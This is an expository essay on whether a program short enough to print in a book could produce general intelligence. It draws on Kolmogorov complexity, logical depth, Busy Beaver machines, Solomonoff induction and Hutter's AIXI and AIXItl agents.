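# Can a Short Program Produce General Intelligence? Program Length, Running Time and the Intricacy of the Result

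## What "short" and "simple" mean for a program

A computer program can be far smaller than its output. A few lines of code can print the digits of pi until the machine runs out of memory, and anyone who saw only the digits would find no pattern in them. Evolution may be another example, since a process with a few basic rules has produced brains over billions of years. It is an open question whether a program short enough to print in a book could, given enough computation, become as generally capable as a person. A 300-page book holds roughly 600,000 characters, or about five million bits. If such a program exists, the intricacy of a mind can come from running something small for a very long time. Otherwise, whatever produces a mind must itself be long and intricate, or must get the missing detail from somewhere else.

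The word "complexity" brings to mind a huge machine full of gears, as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky remarks in *Complexity and Intelligence* (2008), but its mathematical meaning is very different. The mathematical meaning is more exact, so it is a better starting point.

### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the object and then stops. The definition doesn't limit how long the program runs or how much memory it uses. Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin arrived at the idea independently between 1960 and 1966.

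The definition seems to depend on the programming language, and it does, but only up to a point. Suppose the shortest Java program for some object is 5,000 bits long. A programmer who prefers LISP, an older language, can write a Java compiler in LISP and attach the Java program to it. The two together form a LISP program for the same object, and its length is 5,000 bits plus the compiler. The compiler stays the same whatever the object is. By this argument Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, show that for any two general-purpose languages the two complexities of an object x satisfy

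|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ C,

where C depends on the pair of languages and not on x. This C is the language constant.

The constant hardly matters for very long objects, but it can outweigh everything else for short ones. Grünwald and Vitányi say that giving a definite number for one object's complexity is "not very meaningful". The mathematics allows a language in which a single letter stands for a complete artificial mind. Intelligence would then have a one-letter program, and all the difficulty would be in the compiler. A fair claim about a short program for intelligence therefore has to assume an ordinary language and count any libraries the program calls. Compression contests have met the same problem. Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* ranks programs by how small they can make a billion bytes of English Wikipedia, and adds the size of the decompression program to the score so that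 nobody gains by storing the text there.

No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every object. Suppose a 50,000-bit program could. A programmer could then put it inside a loop that goes through all strings, shortest first, and prints the first one whose complexity is at least a million bits. The loop adds perhaps a few hundred bits. The result is a program of little more than 50,000 bits that prints a string no program under a million bits can print, which is a contradiction. (If the supposed program were longer than a million bits, the programmer could write a larger number into the loop, which would add very few bits.) This is a version of an old paradox about "the least number that nobody can describe in under twenty words", a phrase that itself describes the number in under twenty words.

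The length of any program that prints an object is an upper bound on the object's complexity, and file compressors such as gzip find such bounds automatically. Aaronson's *In Defense of Kolmogorov Complexity* gives comparing DNA sequences as an example of where these bounds are useful. But there is no general way to tell when the shortest program has been found, because some shorter candidates are still running and might yet print the object. Mahoney's *Data Compression Explained* (2010) describes a theorem that sets a similar limit on proof. Any sound set of axioms can prove only finitely many strings incompressible, none of them much longer than the axioms themselves.

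This makes the evidence about intelligence lopsided. A working example would show that a short program can produce general intelligence, but even a long search that failed to find one would not prove that none exists.

### Three strings of a million bits

We can compare three strings, each a million bits long (125,000 bytes). The first is all zeros, the second contains the first million binary digits of pi, and the third records a million flips of a fair coin. People use similar files to test compression software. The Canterbury Corpus's *Descriptions of the corpora* lists a file with one letter repeated 100,000 times, a file of random characters, and the first million decimal digits of pi.

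A one-line loop prints the million zeros. Apart from the loop, the program has to contain only the number one million, which takes about 20 bits.

For the coin flips, almost certainly no program is much shorter than one that contains the whole string and prints it. There are 2ⁿ strings of length n but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ programs shorter than n − k bits, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in 2ᵏ has a program that saves more than k bits. Leaving aside a little overhead for the print command, the chance that a million coin flips have a program more than 100 bits shorter than themselves is below one in 2¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10³⁰.

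An ordinary compressor can't shorten the digits of pi any more than it can shorten the coin flips. In *OT Best way to compress files with digits* (2014), a mailing-list exchange, David Haller ran the compressor lzip on a text file of digits and got 3.53 bits per digit. The best possible figure for random digits is 3.32. Lzip removed only the waste of storing each digit as an eight-bit character. Binary digits packed eight to a byte have no such waste, so a compressor should leave the pi string at about the same length.

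The pi string, however, has a short program. In *Unbounded Spigot Algorithms for the Digits of Pi*, Gibbons gives a four-line Haskell program of under 200 characters that produces decimal digits of pi without end. Changing its four tens to twos gives binary digits after the initial 3, and a few more characters stop it at a million. The pi string's Kolmogorov complexity in Haskell is therefore at most a couple of thousand bits, compared with roughly a million for the third string. For a million decimal digits, Mahoney gives a size of about 415,241 bytes if the digits are treated as random, and 52 bytes for the smallest programs that print pi.

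Someone who examined the second string with the usual tools would wrongly conclude that it had no short description. A brain or a trained network could also have a short description that these tools miss. That possibility doesn't show that either one does, since the great majority of strings that look random have no short program.

### Four properties that "simple" runs together

People call a program simple when it is short, runs quickly, uses one method rather than many, or is easy for others to find or understand. A program can have any one of these properties without another, and most of the examples are programs that compute pi.

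Gibbons concedes that his four-line program can't compete in speed with the best algorithms for pi. Bellard's *TinyPI* is faster, with a running time that grows nearly in proportion to the number of digits, but it takes up 14 kilobytes on Linux. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't take running time into account, but related measures such as logical depth and Levin complexity do.

Short programs can also be very hard to read. Dik Winter wrote a 160-byte C program that prints 800 digits of pi. Ben Lynn, in *Computing Pi in C*, needed about thirty lines to set it out legibly. After working through the mathematics, he was still unsure why the program never prints five digits at a step that should print four.

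Using a single method doesn't make a program easy to get right either. Rabinowitz and Wagon's algorithm, which programs of this kind are based on, works through one series in one loop. According to Gibbons, the code at the end of their paper used one term too few and sometimes printed an incorrect last digit.

A program's length also doesn't depend on how many methods it uses. Grünwald and Vitányi describe a sequence that takes each bit from the number e²·³ if the previous bit was a one, and from 1/π if it was a zero. A program for it needs two separate calculations and a rule for switching between them, but is still short. The program for the coin flips uses only one method, printing the bits it contains, but is a million bits long.

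A program can be small and fast but practically impossible to find from its output. Mahoney gives the example of a million zero bytes encrypted with AES, a standard cipher, using a short key. The program that does this is small and finishes almost instantly, but anyone with the output and not the key sees what looks like random data. If the key were long and random, they would have no practical way to recover the program, because trying every key would be hopelessly slow.

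These distinctions matter for intelligence because a short program that produces it might need more computation than the universe can supply, or might be impossible for anyone to discover. The program might also produce a mind with hundreds of specialised parts. This last possibility is relevant to a separate dispute about whether general ability comes from one method applied across domains (compact intelligence) or from many specialised methods joined together (ensemble intelligence).

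### Seed program, data and finished system

"Specification" is also ambiguous. It can mean the seed program that starts a process of search, evolution or learning, the data or environment that program interacts with as it runs, or the finished system, whether a mind, an organism or a trained network. For a large language model, which learns to predict text, these are the training code, the text and the trained network.

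A simple inequality connects them. Anyone who has the seed program and the data can reproduce the finished system by running one on the other, so

K(finished system) ≤ length of seed program + length of data + a constant,

where the data include any random numbers that the process draws. If there are no data at all, the finished system can grow to any size while its Kolmogorov complexity stays at or below the length of the seed, give or take the constant. Yudkowsky imagines a program that simulates the evolution of 10⁴⁴ organisms, one estimate of how many creatures have ever lived on Earth, and prints the highest scorer. The winner might be as intricate as any animal. In the mathematical sense it is no more complex than the rules of the tournament.

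A short seed gives a short description of a mind only if a short rule also picks the mind out. In the example above, that rule is the instruction to print the highest scorer. A program that prints every possible string in order is only a few bytes long, and its output includes a full description of every possible mind. Nobody would count it as a short program for intelligence, because it doesn't pick out any of those minds. Yudkowsky makes a related point about the physical world. The laws of physics might fit into something like 500 bits, and a program that ran them would generate the entire universe. To print the Earth alone, the program would also have to specify where the Earth is, which could take vastly more bits.

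The length of the shortest program also depends on whether it must produce one particular mind or any mind that is good enough. An adult's brain carries the traces of decades of chance events, and a program that reproduced it exactly would have to contain or generate those traces. General intelligence requires only a program that ends up as able as a person, and the shortest such program could be much shorter than the shortest one for any given individual.

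Claims about "the complexity of intelligence" often shift from one of these things to another. Someone who cites the brain's wiring as proof that no short program could lead to a mind is drawing a conclusion about the seed from the finished system. Arguing that intelligence must be simple because natural selection is simple is the same mistake in reverse, and it also leaves out the environment. Yudkowsky rebuts a third such argument, that a closed system cannot raise its own Kolmogorov complexity and so cannot make itself more intelligent without a large amount of outside data. The premise is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow. A system that stores a million coin flips raises its complexity by about a million bits without learning to do anything new.

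### What counts as general intelligence

"As generally capable as a person" also needs a definition. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, compared many definitions of intelligence, mostly by psychologists, and found a common core, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which they then turned into a formula. *What is Intelligence?* (2013), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, starts from the same idea but also considers resources. If two agents reach their goals equally well, the one that needs far fewer resources seems more intelligent, so MIRI proposes dividing the achievement by the resources used. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's definition, quoted in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, also mentions limited resources and counts time among them.

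A working definition of general intelligence is the efficient achievement of goals across many domains. This is vague, as MIRI admits of its own version, because there is no agreed list of domains or agreed way to weigh success against the resources used. But it is based on a system's performance and leaves the mechanism open. A definition that specified a single reasoning faculty, or a great store of knowledge, would presuppose an answer to whether the program had to be long.

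The word "efficient" excludes brute force. A system that tries a vast number of possible solutions may eventually find one that works, but Legg and Hutter observe that this might not take much intelligence. The requirement applies only to the finished system, so a seed program may use an astronomical amount of computation to produce it, provided the result can handle new problems in reasonable time.

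Legg and Hutter also ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child adapts quickly but can do much less, so the answer depends on how much time the child has to learn before the test. A seed program is a more extreme case. It may be able to do nothing useful at the start, so it can be compared with a person only after it has finished running or learning.

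## How a short program can have an intricate product: evolution as the example

In natural selection, organisms copy themselves with occasional errors, and the copies that reproduce best become more common. Nothing in these rules describes a brain. Yudkowsky's *Complexity and Intelligence* uses a simulated tournament of 10⁴⁴ organisms to show how little an intricate result can add to the length of its shortest description. His figures are easy to check, but they hold only if nothing in the process is truly random.

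### Pointing to one thing in a large collection

A program that picks out the Earth in Yudkowsky's 500-bit universe has to be far longer than 500 bits, because it must also specify where the Earth is. Directions to a city are short, he says, compared with directions to one grain of sand on one of its beaches. Similarly, a very simple equation generates the Mandelbrot set, a fractal, but a program that draws one particular swirl in it must also specify the swirl's location.

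If a program can list N things in a fixed order, a program for any one of them needs only the first program and a position in the list, so

K(one item) ≤ K(the whole list) + log₂ N + a small constant.

The number of bits needed to pick out the Earth therefore depends on how many candidate planets there are. If the universe had a single history and 10²⁴ planets, picking out the Earth would take about 80 bits, and the program for the Earth would be only about 580 bits long. Yudkowsky's claim is much stronger because he includes every quantum branch, meaning every way chance events at the atomic scale could have gone. There are then so many slightly different Earths that picking out this one takes about as many bits as listing the positions of all its atoms. The Earth has about 10⁵⁰ atoms, so this would take more than 10⁵⁰ bits instead of 80.

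### The cost of naming one organism

The simulated evolution has far fewer candidates. Suppose its program is 10 kilobytes (80,000 bits) long, and each organism's genome has 500,000 letters from a four-letter alphabet (a million bits). The winner's Kolmogorov complexity is then at most 80,000 bits.

Any of the losers costs slightly more. The program can number the organisms in the order of their birth, and

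log₂ 10⁴⁴ = 44 × log₂ 10 ≈ 44 × 3.32 ≈ 146.

A number of about 146 bits, the size of 18 characters of text, is enough to identify any organism that ever lived in the simulation. Each organism therefore has a description of at most about 80,146 bits, however elaborate its body. Specifying one of 10¹⁶ moments in its life would add another 53 bits.

Yudkowsky's claim that a closed system with no source of true randomness can never increase in Kolmogorov complexity is very slightly too strong. The state at a given step can need a longer description than the starting program, because the description has to include the step number. But the increase can't be much more than the logarithm of that number, which is about 200 bits after 10⁶⁰ steps and far too small to affect his conclusion.

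### What random mutations add

This no longer holds if the mutations are truly random. Yudkowsky imagines someone reaching into the simulation and making a few million random changes. The complexity of the whole system would rise sharply, because an exact description would now have to include the changes. If the person had made them for a purpose, the description could include the purpose instead.

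In a genome of 500,000 letters, specifying one random substitution takes about 19 bits for its position and 1.6 for the new letter. Specifying a thousand of them takes about 12,000 bits, which is less than a thousand times 20.5 because the order of the changes doesn't matter. That is roughly eighty times the number of bits needed to name one organism among 10⁴⁴. Almost certainly no short program generates those 12,000 bits, for the same reason that almost no sequence of coin flips has a short program.

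Most accidents of evolution leave no trace in the surviving organism, so a program that describes the organism can omit them. Nor does the program need to be much longer than the genome, since it can always print the genome letter by letter. Its minimum length depends on how many accidents survive in the organism. In *Complexity in the Universe*, the IBM physicist Charles Bennett discusses "frozen accidents", evolutionary choices that could just as well have gone the other way. As evidence, he cites non-coding DNA and the fact that proteins with apparently identical functions differ by several percent between species. He concludes that such accidents take up at least several percent of a genome's coding capacity, and that two cells from opposite ends of a higher organism therefore share information in the hundred-megabit range. If his estimate is even roughly right, no short program could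 be expected to print a particular animal's genome.

The accidents may not matter much for intelligence, though. If a choice could have gone the other way without harm, a computer can make it with a pseudorandom number generator, a short program whose output passes for random. If the generator started from a 256-bit number, the run would look just as full of accidents as before, but specifying any particular run would add only those 256 bits and the generator's code to the program's length. Bennett's *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012) applies the same idea to the Earth. If pseudorandom choices had replaced every chance event in its history, the planet's complex objects "would have very little Kolmogorov complexity".

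Intelligence may have needed extraordinary luck to evolve, but that would add little to the program's length. Suppose that only one run in 10³⁰ ends in an intelligent organism. The program would then have to include a lucky starting number for the random number generator, which takes about 100 bits. But anyone who didn't already know a lucky number would have to try around 10³⁰ runs to find one, which would take an enormous amount of time. True randomness is therefore a strong reason to doubt that any particular human being has a short description, but a much weaker reason to doubt that some equally able creature has one.

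### Why a closed system can still improve

The argument that a closed system cannot make itself more intelligent without outside data starts from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop. No program can solve this for all programs. One might solve it for all programs up to a certain size, but that size can't exceed the program's own complexity by more than a constant. Otherwise, a second program could use the first to find every program up to that size that halts, run them all, and print the first string that none of them printed. The second program would only need to be slightly longer than the first, so it would fall within the size limit and print a string that no program within that limit can print, which is a contradiction.

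So a solver with a larger range must be more complex. According to this argument, a closed system cannot extend its range because it cannot become more complex, so a solver must get the extra complexity through its senses.

Yudkowsky accepts the theorem but calls the conclusion "formally a non-sequitur". The theorem sets an upper limit on what a system of a given complexity can do, and the argument treats that limit as the system's actual ability. His example is a Turing machine, a minimal model of a computer with an unlimited tape and a table of instructions. The number of "states" in the table measures the machine's size. A 500-state machine might in principle solve the halting problem for machines of about 500 states, but Yudkowsky writes that he would "drop dead of shock" if a 500-state machine solved it for all machines of up to 50. A system that far below its limit could improve a lot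 without becoming more complex.

He also asks what such a system could learn about mathematics from the outside world. With enough memory, a closed system could write out every experience it might have over some period, together with its own reaction to each one, and its Kolmogorov complexity would stay the same. So if it saw a brilliant proof written in the sky, it would learn nothing that it couldn't have worked out without seeing it. The exception would be something like a light in the sky that flashed correct answers to halting questions, but the system couldn't check the answers and would need to have trusted the light from the start.

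This part of the reply assumes unlimited computation. A proof written in the sky could save a system with limited time an impossibly long search. Yudkowsky also grants that a system has to look outside to learn where in the universe it is. His reply therefore refutes the claim that improvement in principle requires outside data, but leaves open how much data a practical system needs.

His most extreme example is a 400-bit program that produces an entire universe, including a civilisation far larger than anything our telescopes can see. The civilisation contains only 400 bits in the mathematical sense, far fewer than the person who wrote the program, but it would be vastly better at mathematics. Describing one mind within it could take many more bits than describing the whole civilisation, because the description would have to say where that mind was. Those extra bits wouldn't make the mind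 more capable than the civilisation.

### What the low figure leaves out

Kolmogorov complexity is mathematically convenient, but it arguably doesn't capture what people usually mean by "complex". The tournament's winner might have thousands of parts that work only in combination, and a biologist might need years to understand them. Learning that a 10-kilobyte program had produced the animal wouldn't shorten the work. Mathematics has similar cases. Quite a short program can go through all possible proofs in order of length and print the first valid proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. That proof therefore has low Kolmogorov complexity, but mathematicians would still find it very hard to understand.

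Yudkowsky would agree with much of this. He says that a whole ecology may be implicit in one self-replicating strand of RNA, but that the ecology can still do far more impressive things than the strand. His point is about the length of the seed program, and he doesn't deny that the product is intricate.

Kolmogorov complexity is also highest for sequences of coin flips, which have no organisation. Szabo's *Measuring Complexity* (1994) compares a hot gas with the DNA of a California condor. Both take many bits to describe, but the process that creates the gas doesn't favour one arrangement over another. So one can object both that the measure is too low for organisms with a long history and that it is too high for noise. Several other measures address one or both objections.

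### Logical depth

Bennett's own measure, logical depth, is the running time needed to produce an object from a description close to its shortest one. Bennett reasons that an object's shortest program is its most plausible explanation, so the number of steps this program takes is the length of the object's most plausible history. Formally, an object is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than d steps can itself be compressed by at least s bits.

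The parameter s is needed because the running time of the shortest program alone is a fragile measure. A program only a few bits longer might produce the same object much faster. With s set at 100, anyone who claims that the object had a quicker origin has to accept 100 bits of arbitrary assumptions, which is like accepting that a fair coin came up tails 100 times in a row. Antunes, Souto and Vitanyi (2017) express the same idea by defining depth at significance b as the least time in which a "b-incompressible" program can compute the string.

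A million zeros are shallow, because a short loop prints them quickly. A million coin flips are also shallow, because the program that contains and prints them is about as short as any and takes hardly any time. Bennett says the second million digits of pi might be deep, since a small, slow program outputs them, but he adds that this is unproven. Fast pi programs like Bellard's suggest that the digits aren't very deep.

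The winner of the evolutionary tournament could be deeper by many orders of magnitude. If simulating each of the 10⁴⁴ organisms takes 10¹⁶ steps, the whole run takes 10⁶⁰ steps. A computer performing 10¹⁸ steps a second would need 10⁴² seconds, about two trillion trillion times the age of the universe.

The winner is that deep only if the run has no shortcut. A program that counts to 10⁶⁰ and then prints a row of zeros takes just as long, but its output is shallow, because another program can print the zeros without counting. Bennett gives old rocks as a physical example. Their isotopes show their great age, but the rocks are not deep if a computer could quickly simulate their long, uneventful history.

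A fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast random process can do so only with low probability. Bennett calls this the slow growth law. In his example, someone adds a single bacterium to a flask of sterile nutrient solution, and the flask soon fills with its descendants. Nearly all the increase in depth happens when the first bacterium goes in, rather than as it multiplies, because it carries the evidence of a very long evolution.

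If minds are deep, the law implies that no program could produce a mind quickly from shallow starting materials. A short program might still produce one quickly from materials that are already deep, such as the contents of a library, because the slow part of the work has already happened.

When pseudorandom choices replace the random ones in the derandomised Earth, Kolmogorov complexity falls sharply, but by Bennett's account depth stays about the same. His measure therefore addresses both complaints, since it is low for noise and can be very high for an evolved organism with a short description.

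Depth, like Kolmogorov complexity, cannot be computed in general, and nobody can prove that a given object is shallow. Bennett concedes that he cannot give an example of a system that provably generates very great depth relative to the memory it uses, because mathematicians have not ruled out that all such computations have fast shortcuts. The claim that evolution has no shortcut is plausible but unproven.

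Depth also differs from ability, since fossils and dead bodies are deep too. Bennett calls a deep object "wise" if it makes a large and interesting family of other deep objects easy to compute, which is closer to intelligence. He contrasts wise objects with Chaitin's omega, the probability that a randomly chosen program halts. Omega is shallow and looks completely random. Its first n binary digits contain enough information to settle which programs of up to n bits halt, but extracting the answers takes so long that the number is useless in practice.

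### Levin complexity and fixed time limits

Another way of taking time into account is to add it to the length of the program. Levin complexity, named after the computer scientist Leonid Levin, is

Kt(x) = the smallest value of [length of p + log₂(running time of p)],

over all programs p that output x. Because of the logarithm, time is cheap. The tournament's 10⁶⁰ steps add log₂ 10⁶⁰ ≈ 199 bits to the 80,000-bit program, an increase of about a quarter of one percent. The same 10⁶⁰ steps could make the winner deeper than any object that human beings have ever computed.

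Bennett sees it as an advantage of logical depth that it doesn't impose an arbitrary rate of exchange between the strength of the evidence and the length of the history. Levin complexity does set a rate between length and time, one bit for each doubling of the running time, but there is a good reason for it. Suppose a search runs all programs side by side and gives each one half as much time as a program one bit shorter. It reaches the output of a program of length ℓ that runs for t steps after about 2^ℓ × t steps in total, so an extra bit of length slows the search by the same factor as a doubling of the running time. In the example, anyone who has the seed program needs 2¹⁹⁹ steps to get the winner, but a blind search for that program could take about 2⁸⁰'¹⁹⁹. Levin complexity is therefore a good guide to how long such a search takes, but not to the length of an object's history.

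We can also look for the shortest program that finishes within a given time limit. If the limit is 10⁶⁰ steps or more, the tournament program qualifies, and the winner's complexity is at most 80,000 bits. If the limit is 10²⁰ steps, it doesn't qualify. Unless there is a shortcut, the best alternative may then be little shorter than a program that prints the genome letter by letter, which would raise the complexity towards a million bits. Someone with realistic computing power could therefore be right to say that the organism has no short description they can use, even though it has one in Kolmogorov's sense. Logical depth is roughly the time limit at which the short description becomes available.

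### Sophistication

Sophistication, a measure due to Moshe Koppel, deals with the complaint about noise in a different way. It splits a near-shortest description of an object into a part that states the object's regularities and a part that fills in the details, and counts only the length of the first part. For the coin flips, the first part is just "a string of a million bits" and everything else is detail, so their sophistication is very low. Goertzel (1992) analyses sophistication together with logical depth in *Measuring Static Complexity*.

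This doesn't help with the evolved organism. The winner's entire description fits into 80,000 bits, so the part that describes its regularities cannot be much longer than that. Truly random mutations don't make that part much longer either, because the rules of the tournament fix the odds of every possible winner, and for a typical winner the rest of the description only records which accidents happened. Sophistication ignores running time, so the anatomy that emerges over 10⁶⁰ steps adds almost nothing to it.

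Later measures combine the two ideas by measuring structure under a limit on computation. Bennett describes Aaronson's proposed measure, "complextropy", which is roughly the length of the smallest program that can efficiently generate a distribution in which no efficient computation can identify the object as unusual. Another such measure, epiplexity, is the structural information that an observer with limited computation can extract from data.

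The table below compares the measures. It uses the 80,000-bit tournament program and the million-bit genome, and assumes that the run has no shortcut.

| Object | Kolmogorov complexity | Levin complexity | Shortest program within 10²⁰ steps | Logical depth | Sophistication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A million zeros | a few hundred bits at most | about 20 bits more | a few hundred bits at most | shallow | very low |
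| A million coin flips | about 1,000,000 bits | about 20 bits more | about 1,000,000 bits | shallow | very low |
| Winner, pseudorandom mutations | at most about 80,000 bits | at most about 80,200 bits | up to about 1,000,000 bits | up to about 10⁶⁰ steps | at most about 80,000 bits |
| Winner, truly random mutations | up to 80,000 bits plus the surviving accidents | about 200 bits more | up to about 1,000,000 bits | up to about 10⁶⁰ steps | at most about 80,000 bits |

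So whether the winner is "simple" depends on the measure. Kolmogorov complexity is the relevant one for whether a short seed program exists. Anyone who has to build or understand the organism without running the whole tournament is better served by depth or time-limited complexity.

### Small machines with enormous running times

A program needs far less than ten kilobytes of code to run for an enormous time. The Busy Beaver problem, which the mathematician Tibor Radó posed in 1962, is to find the longest time a Turing machine of a given size can run before it halts. In Aaronson's version, the tape contains only zeros and ones. For each combination of state and symbol, the machine's table gives one instruction, either to halt or to write a symbol, move one square left or right, and go to some state. BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any n-state machine takes on a blank tape before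 halting. Machines that never halt don't count.

These machines are tiny. The table for a machine with n states has 2n entries, each with 4n + 1 possibilities, so it takes 2n × log₂(4n + 1) bits, or about 44 bits for five states and 56 for six.

The values for one to five states are 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the five-state machine that runs for this long in 1989, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(5)*, but it took until 2024 to prove that no five-state machine runs longer before stopping. The online collaboration bbchallenge produced the proof, which covers roughly 180 million machines and takes a laptop about ten hours to check, according to its announcement, *BB(5) = 47,176,870*. So a machine whose description takes up less space than six characters of text can run for 47 million steps and then stop.

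With six states the numbers leave ordinary notation behind. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* credits a contributor called mxdys with the current record machine, found in June 2025, which runs for more than

10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8

steps. Here 10↑↑8 means a tower of eight tens, each one the exponent of the ten below it. The value of that tower gives the height of a second tower of tens, and the value of the second gives the height of a third. A run of 10⁶⁰ steps is nothing in comparison. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) notes that nobody could physically write such numbers out in standard notation.

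The exact value of BB(6) is unknown. In January 2026 an informal list still had 1,314 undecided machines, according to BusyBeaverWiki. Several of them lead to problems like the difficult Collatz conjecture, which asks where a number ends up when a simple arithmetical rule is applied to it repeatedly. This bears on the argument about closed systems, because the limit in the theorem doesn't explain why these machines remain undecided. Mathematicians and their computers contain vastly more than 56 bits of complexity, yet they can't settle the halting problem for all machines that a 56-bit table can describe.

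The standard axioms of mathematics, if they are consistent, can't prove that certain somewhat larger machines run forever. In October, theHigherGeometer (2026) posted about a 230-state machine that halts if and only if ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, is inconsistent. Its table takes about 4,500 bits. If ZFC is consistent, the machine runs forever, but ZFC can't prove this because, by Gödel's theorem, it can't prove its own consistency. It therefore can't settle the value of BB(230) either. A November post by theHigherGeometer (2026) reported a 192-state machine, found with GPT-6 Astra, that halts if and only if a different set theory, New Foundations, is inconsistent. The smallest number of states for which ZFC can't settle the BB value could be much lower. After the six-state record, Aaronson said in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* that he should lower his guess for this number,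 whatever it had been.

Yudkowsky cites the Busy Beaver problem in support of a bet that a halting machine with only 15 states or so contains a civilisation of the kind he imagines. Its transition table would take about 178 bits. The six-state record makes the running time easy to believe, but it isn't evidence of a civilisation, because a long run can consist almost entirely of repetition. Researchers could never have simulated the previous six-state champion step by step. Instead, BusyBeaverWiki explains, they used software that proves rules about the machine's behaviour and applies them to jump ahead. The five-state champion leaves 4,098 ones on its tape, a number any programmer could print immediately. The records show that small machines can run for a practically unlimited time, but not whether any of them produces something like evolution.

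The tournament has the same gap. Yudkowsky stipulates that the simulated biology produces increasingly intricate organisms, but nobody has exhibited a short program whose organisms become as capable as people. His argument shows that the intricacy of a brain doesn't prove that the process behind it needed a long specification. It doesn't prove that a short one was enough either, since most short programs get stuck in a loop or soon stop, and most strings that look intricate have no short program. Evidence for a short seed has to come from what particular short programs do, or from how much information went into existing minds.

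## What mathematics proves about short universal predictors and agents

Mathematicians have proved a good deal about what certain short programs would do given enough time, although nobody has run a short program that evolved a mind. Most of the proofs concern universal predictors, methods that learn to predict every sequence in some very broad class. Prediction is only part of intelligence, but an agent that can't predict the results of its actions can't choose well among them. Some results suggest that a page of mathematics is enough for general intelligence, but a theorem Shane Legg published in 2006 seems to show the opposite.

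### Solomonoff induction

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to predict any sequence of zeros and ones that a program can generate. The method considers every possible program and gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. Whenever a new symbol arrives, the method drops the programs whose output doesn't match it. It then adds up the weights of the remaining programs that print 0 next and of those that print 1, and predicts the symbol with the larger total. The full version turns the two totals into probabilities. This is an exact form of Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts.

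If a 1,000-bit program generates the sequence, the method makes at most 1,000 mistakes, however long the sequence is. With a suitable encoding, the weights of all programs add up to at most 1. Each wrong prediction eliminates the programs that made it, which held at least half of the remaining weight, so at most 2^(−m) is left after m mistakes. The correct program is never eliminated and its weight is 2^(−1000), so m can't be more than 1,000. Legg, Poland and Zeugmann (2008), in *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models*, give a similar bound for sources that involve chance and compare it to the number of bits a teacher would need to tell the learner the truth.

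Solomonoff induction can be defined in a few lines, but no program of any length can carry it out. Computing the two totals exactly requires knowing which of the remaining programs will ever print another symbol, which is a form of the halting problem. Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction* that every computable version, such as one that gives up on each program after a fixed number of steps, loses the guarantee that made the method attractive, because no computable predictor is reliable on all computable sequences.

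Sterkenburg also doubts that Solomonoff induction is much use as an ideal to aim for. Any predictor counts as an approximation to it, given a suitable programming language and time limit. This is the language constant problem again, and it means that approximating Solomonoff induction is weak evidence that a system is general.

### AIXI and a formula for intelligence

Marcus Hutter extended the idea from prediction to action. At each step in his model, an agent acts and the environment returns an observation and a reward. Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, considers every computable environment that fits the history so far, weights each one by its simplicity, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward.

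The same weights appear in the formula that Legg and Hutter derived from their informal definition of intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ in which the total reward can't exceed 1. Read aloud, it says that the universal intelligence of an agent π is the reward it can expect in each environment, halved once for every bit in the environment's shortest description, and added up over all the environments. An environment that takes 20 bits to describe counts about a thousand times as much as one that takes 30.

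The formula gives higher scores to agents that do well in many environments. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score, because chess is only one environment and a fairly complicated one. Legg and Hutter compare it with a basic learner that records the average reward after each observation-action pair, and then picks the action with the highest average nine times out of ten. The learner scores higher because it can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment. Legg and Hutter don't know how well a human would do, since much of the brain deals with information from human senses. A high score therefore doesn't quite mean that an agent is as generally capable as a person.

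AIXI has the highest possible score by construction, but it isn't computable either. It also ignores computation time. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gives the example of a message encrypted with RSA, a widely used cipher whose public key is the product of two large primes. The key determines the primes, so a very short rule leads from the key and the encrypted message to the original text. AIXI would need very little data to learn this rule, but applying it means factoring the key, which is impractically slow by the methods Hutter has in mind. He regards this separation of data from computation time as one of the main insights behind the theory, because it makes the theory so short.

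### AIXItl and the factor of 2^l

To get an agent that a computer could run in principle, Hutter limited its candidate programs to l bits in length and t steps of running time per turn. The resulting program, AIXItl, first searches all proofs up to some length in a formal logic to find programs of up to l bits that provably never overestimate their future reward. On each turn it runs all of these programs, each of which outputs an action and an estimate of the reward, and takes the action with the highest estimate.

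Hutter shows that AIXItl is at least as intelligent, in a sense based on these estimates, as any agent within the limits l and t. If a program that outperforms people exists, AIXItl should also outperform them once l and t are large enough.

AIXItl is also short. It needs an interpreter for a programming language, a proof checker and some loops. Programmers have written small interpreters and proof checkers in a few hundred lines each, so AIXItl would probably take a few hundred thousand bits at most, well below the five million in a 300-page book. The limits are numbers in the code, so raising l from a thousand bits to a billion makes AIXItl only about 20 bits longer.

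The running time is impractically long. There are about 2^l programs to run, so each turn takes about t × 2^l steps. If l is 1,000 bits, or 125 characters of text, 2^l is about 10³⁰¹. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second would complete about 4 × 10³⁵ steps in the age of the universe. Even if t were a single step, the computer could finish one turn in that time only if l were at most 118 bits, or about 15 characters. With a more reasonable t of a billion steps, the limit falls to 88 bits, or 11 characters, and no one expects a program that short to be intelligent.

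The preparation takes even longer. Checking all proofs of up to P bits takes on the order of P² × 2^P steps, and P is typically much larger than l because a proof about a program has to contain the program.

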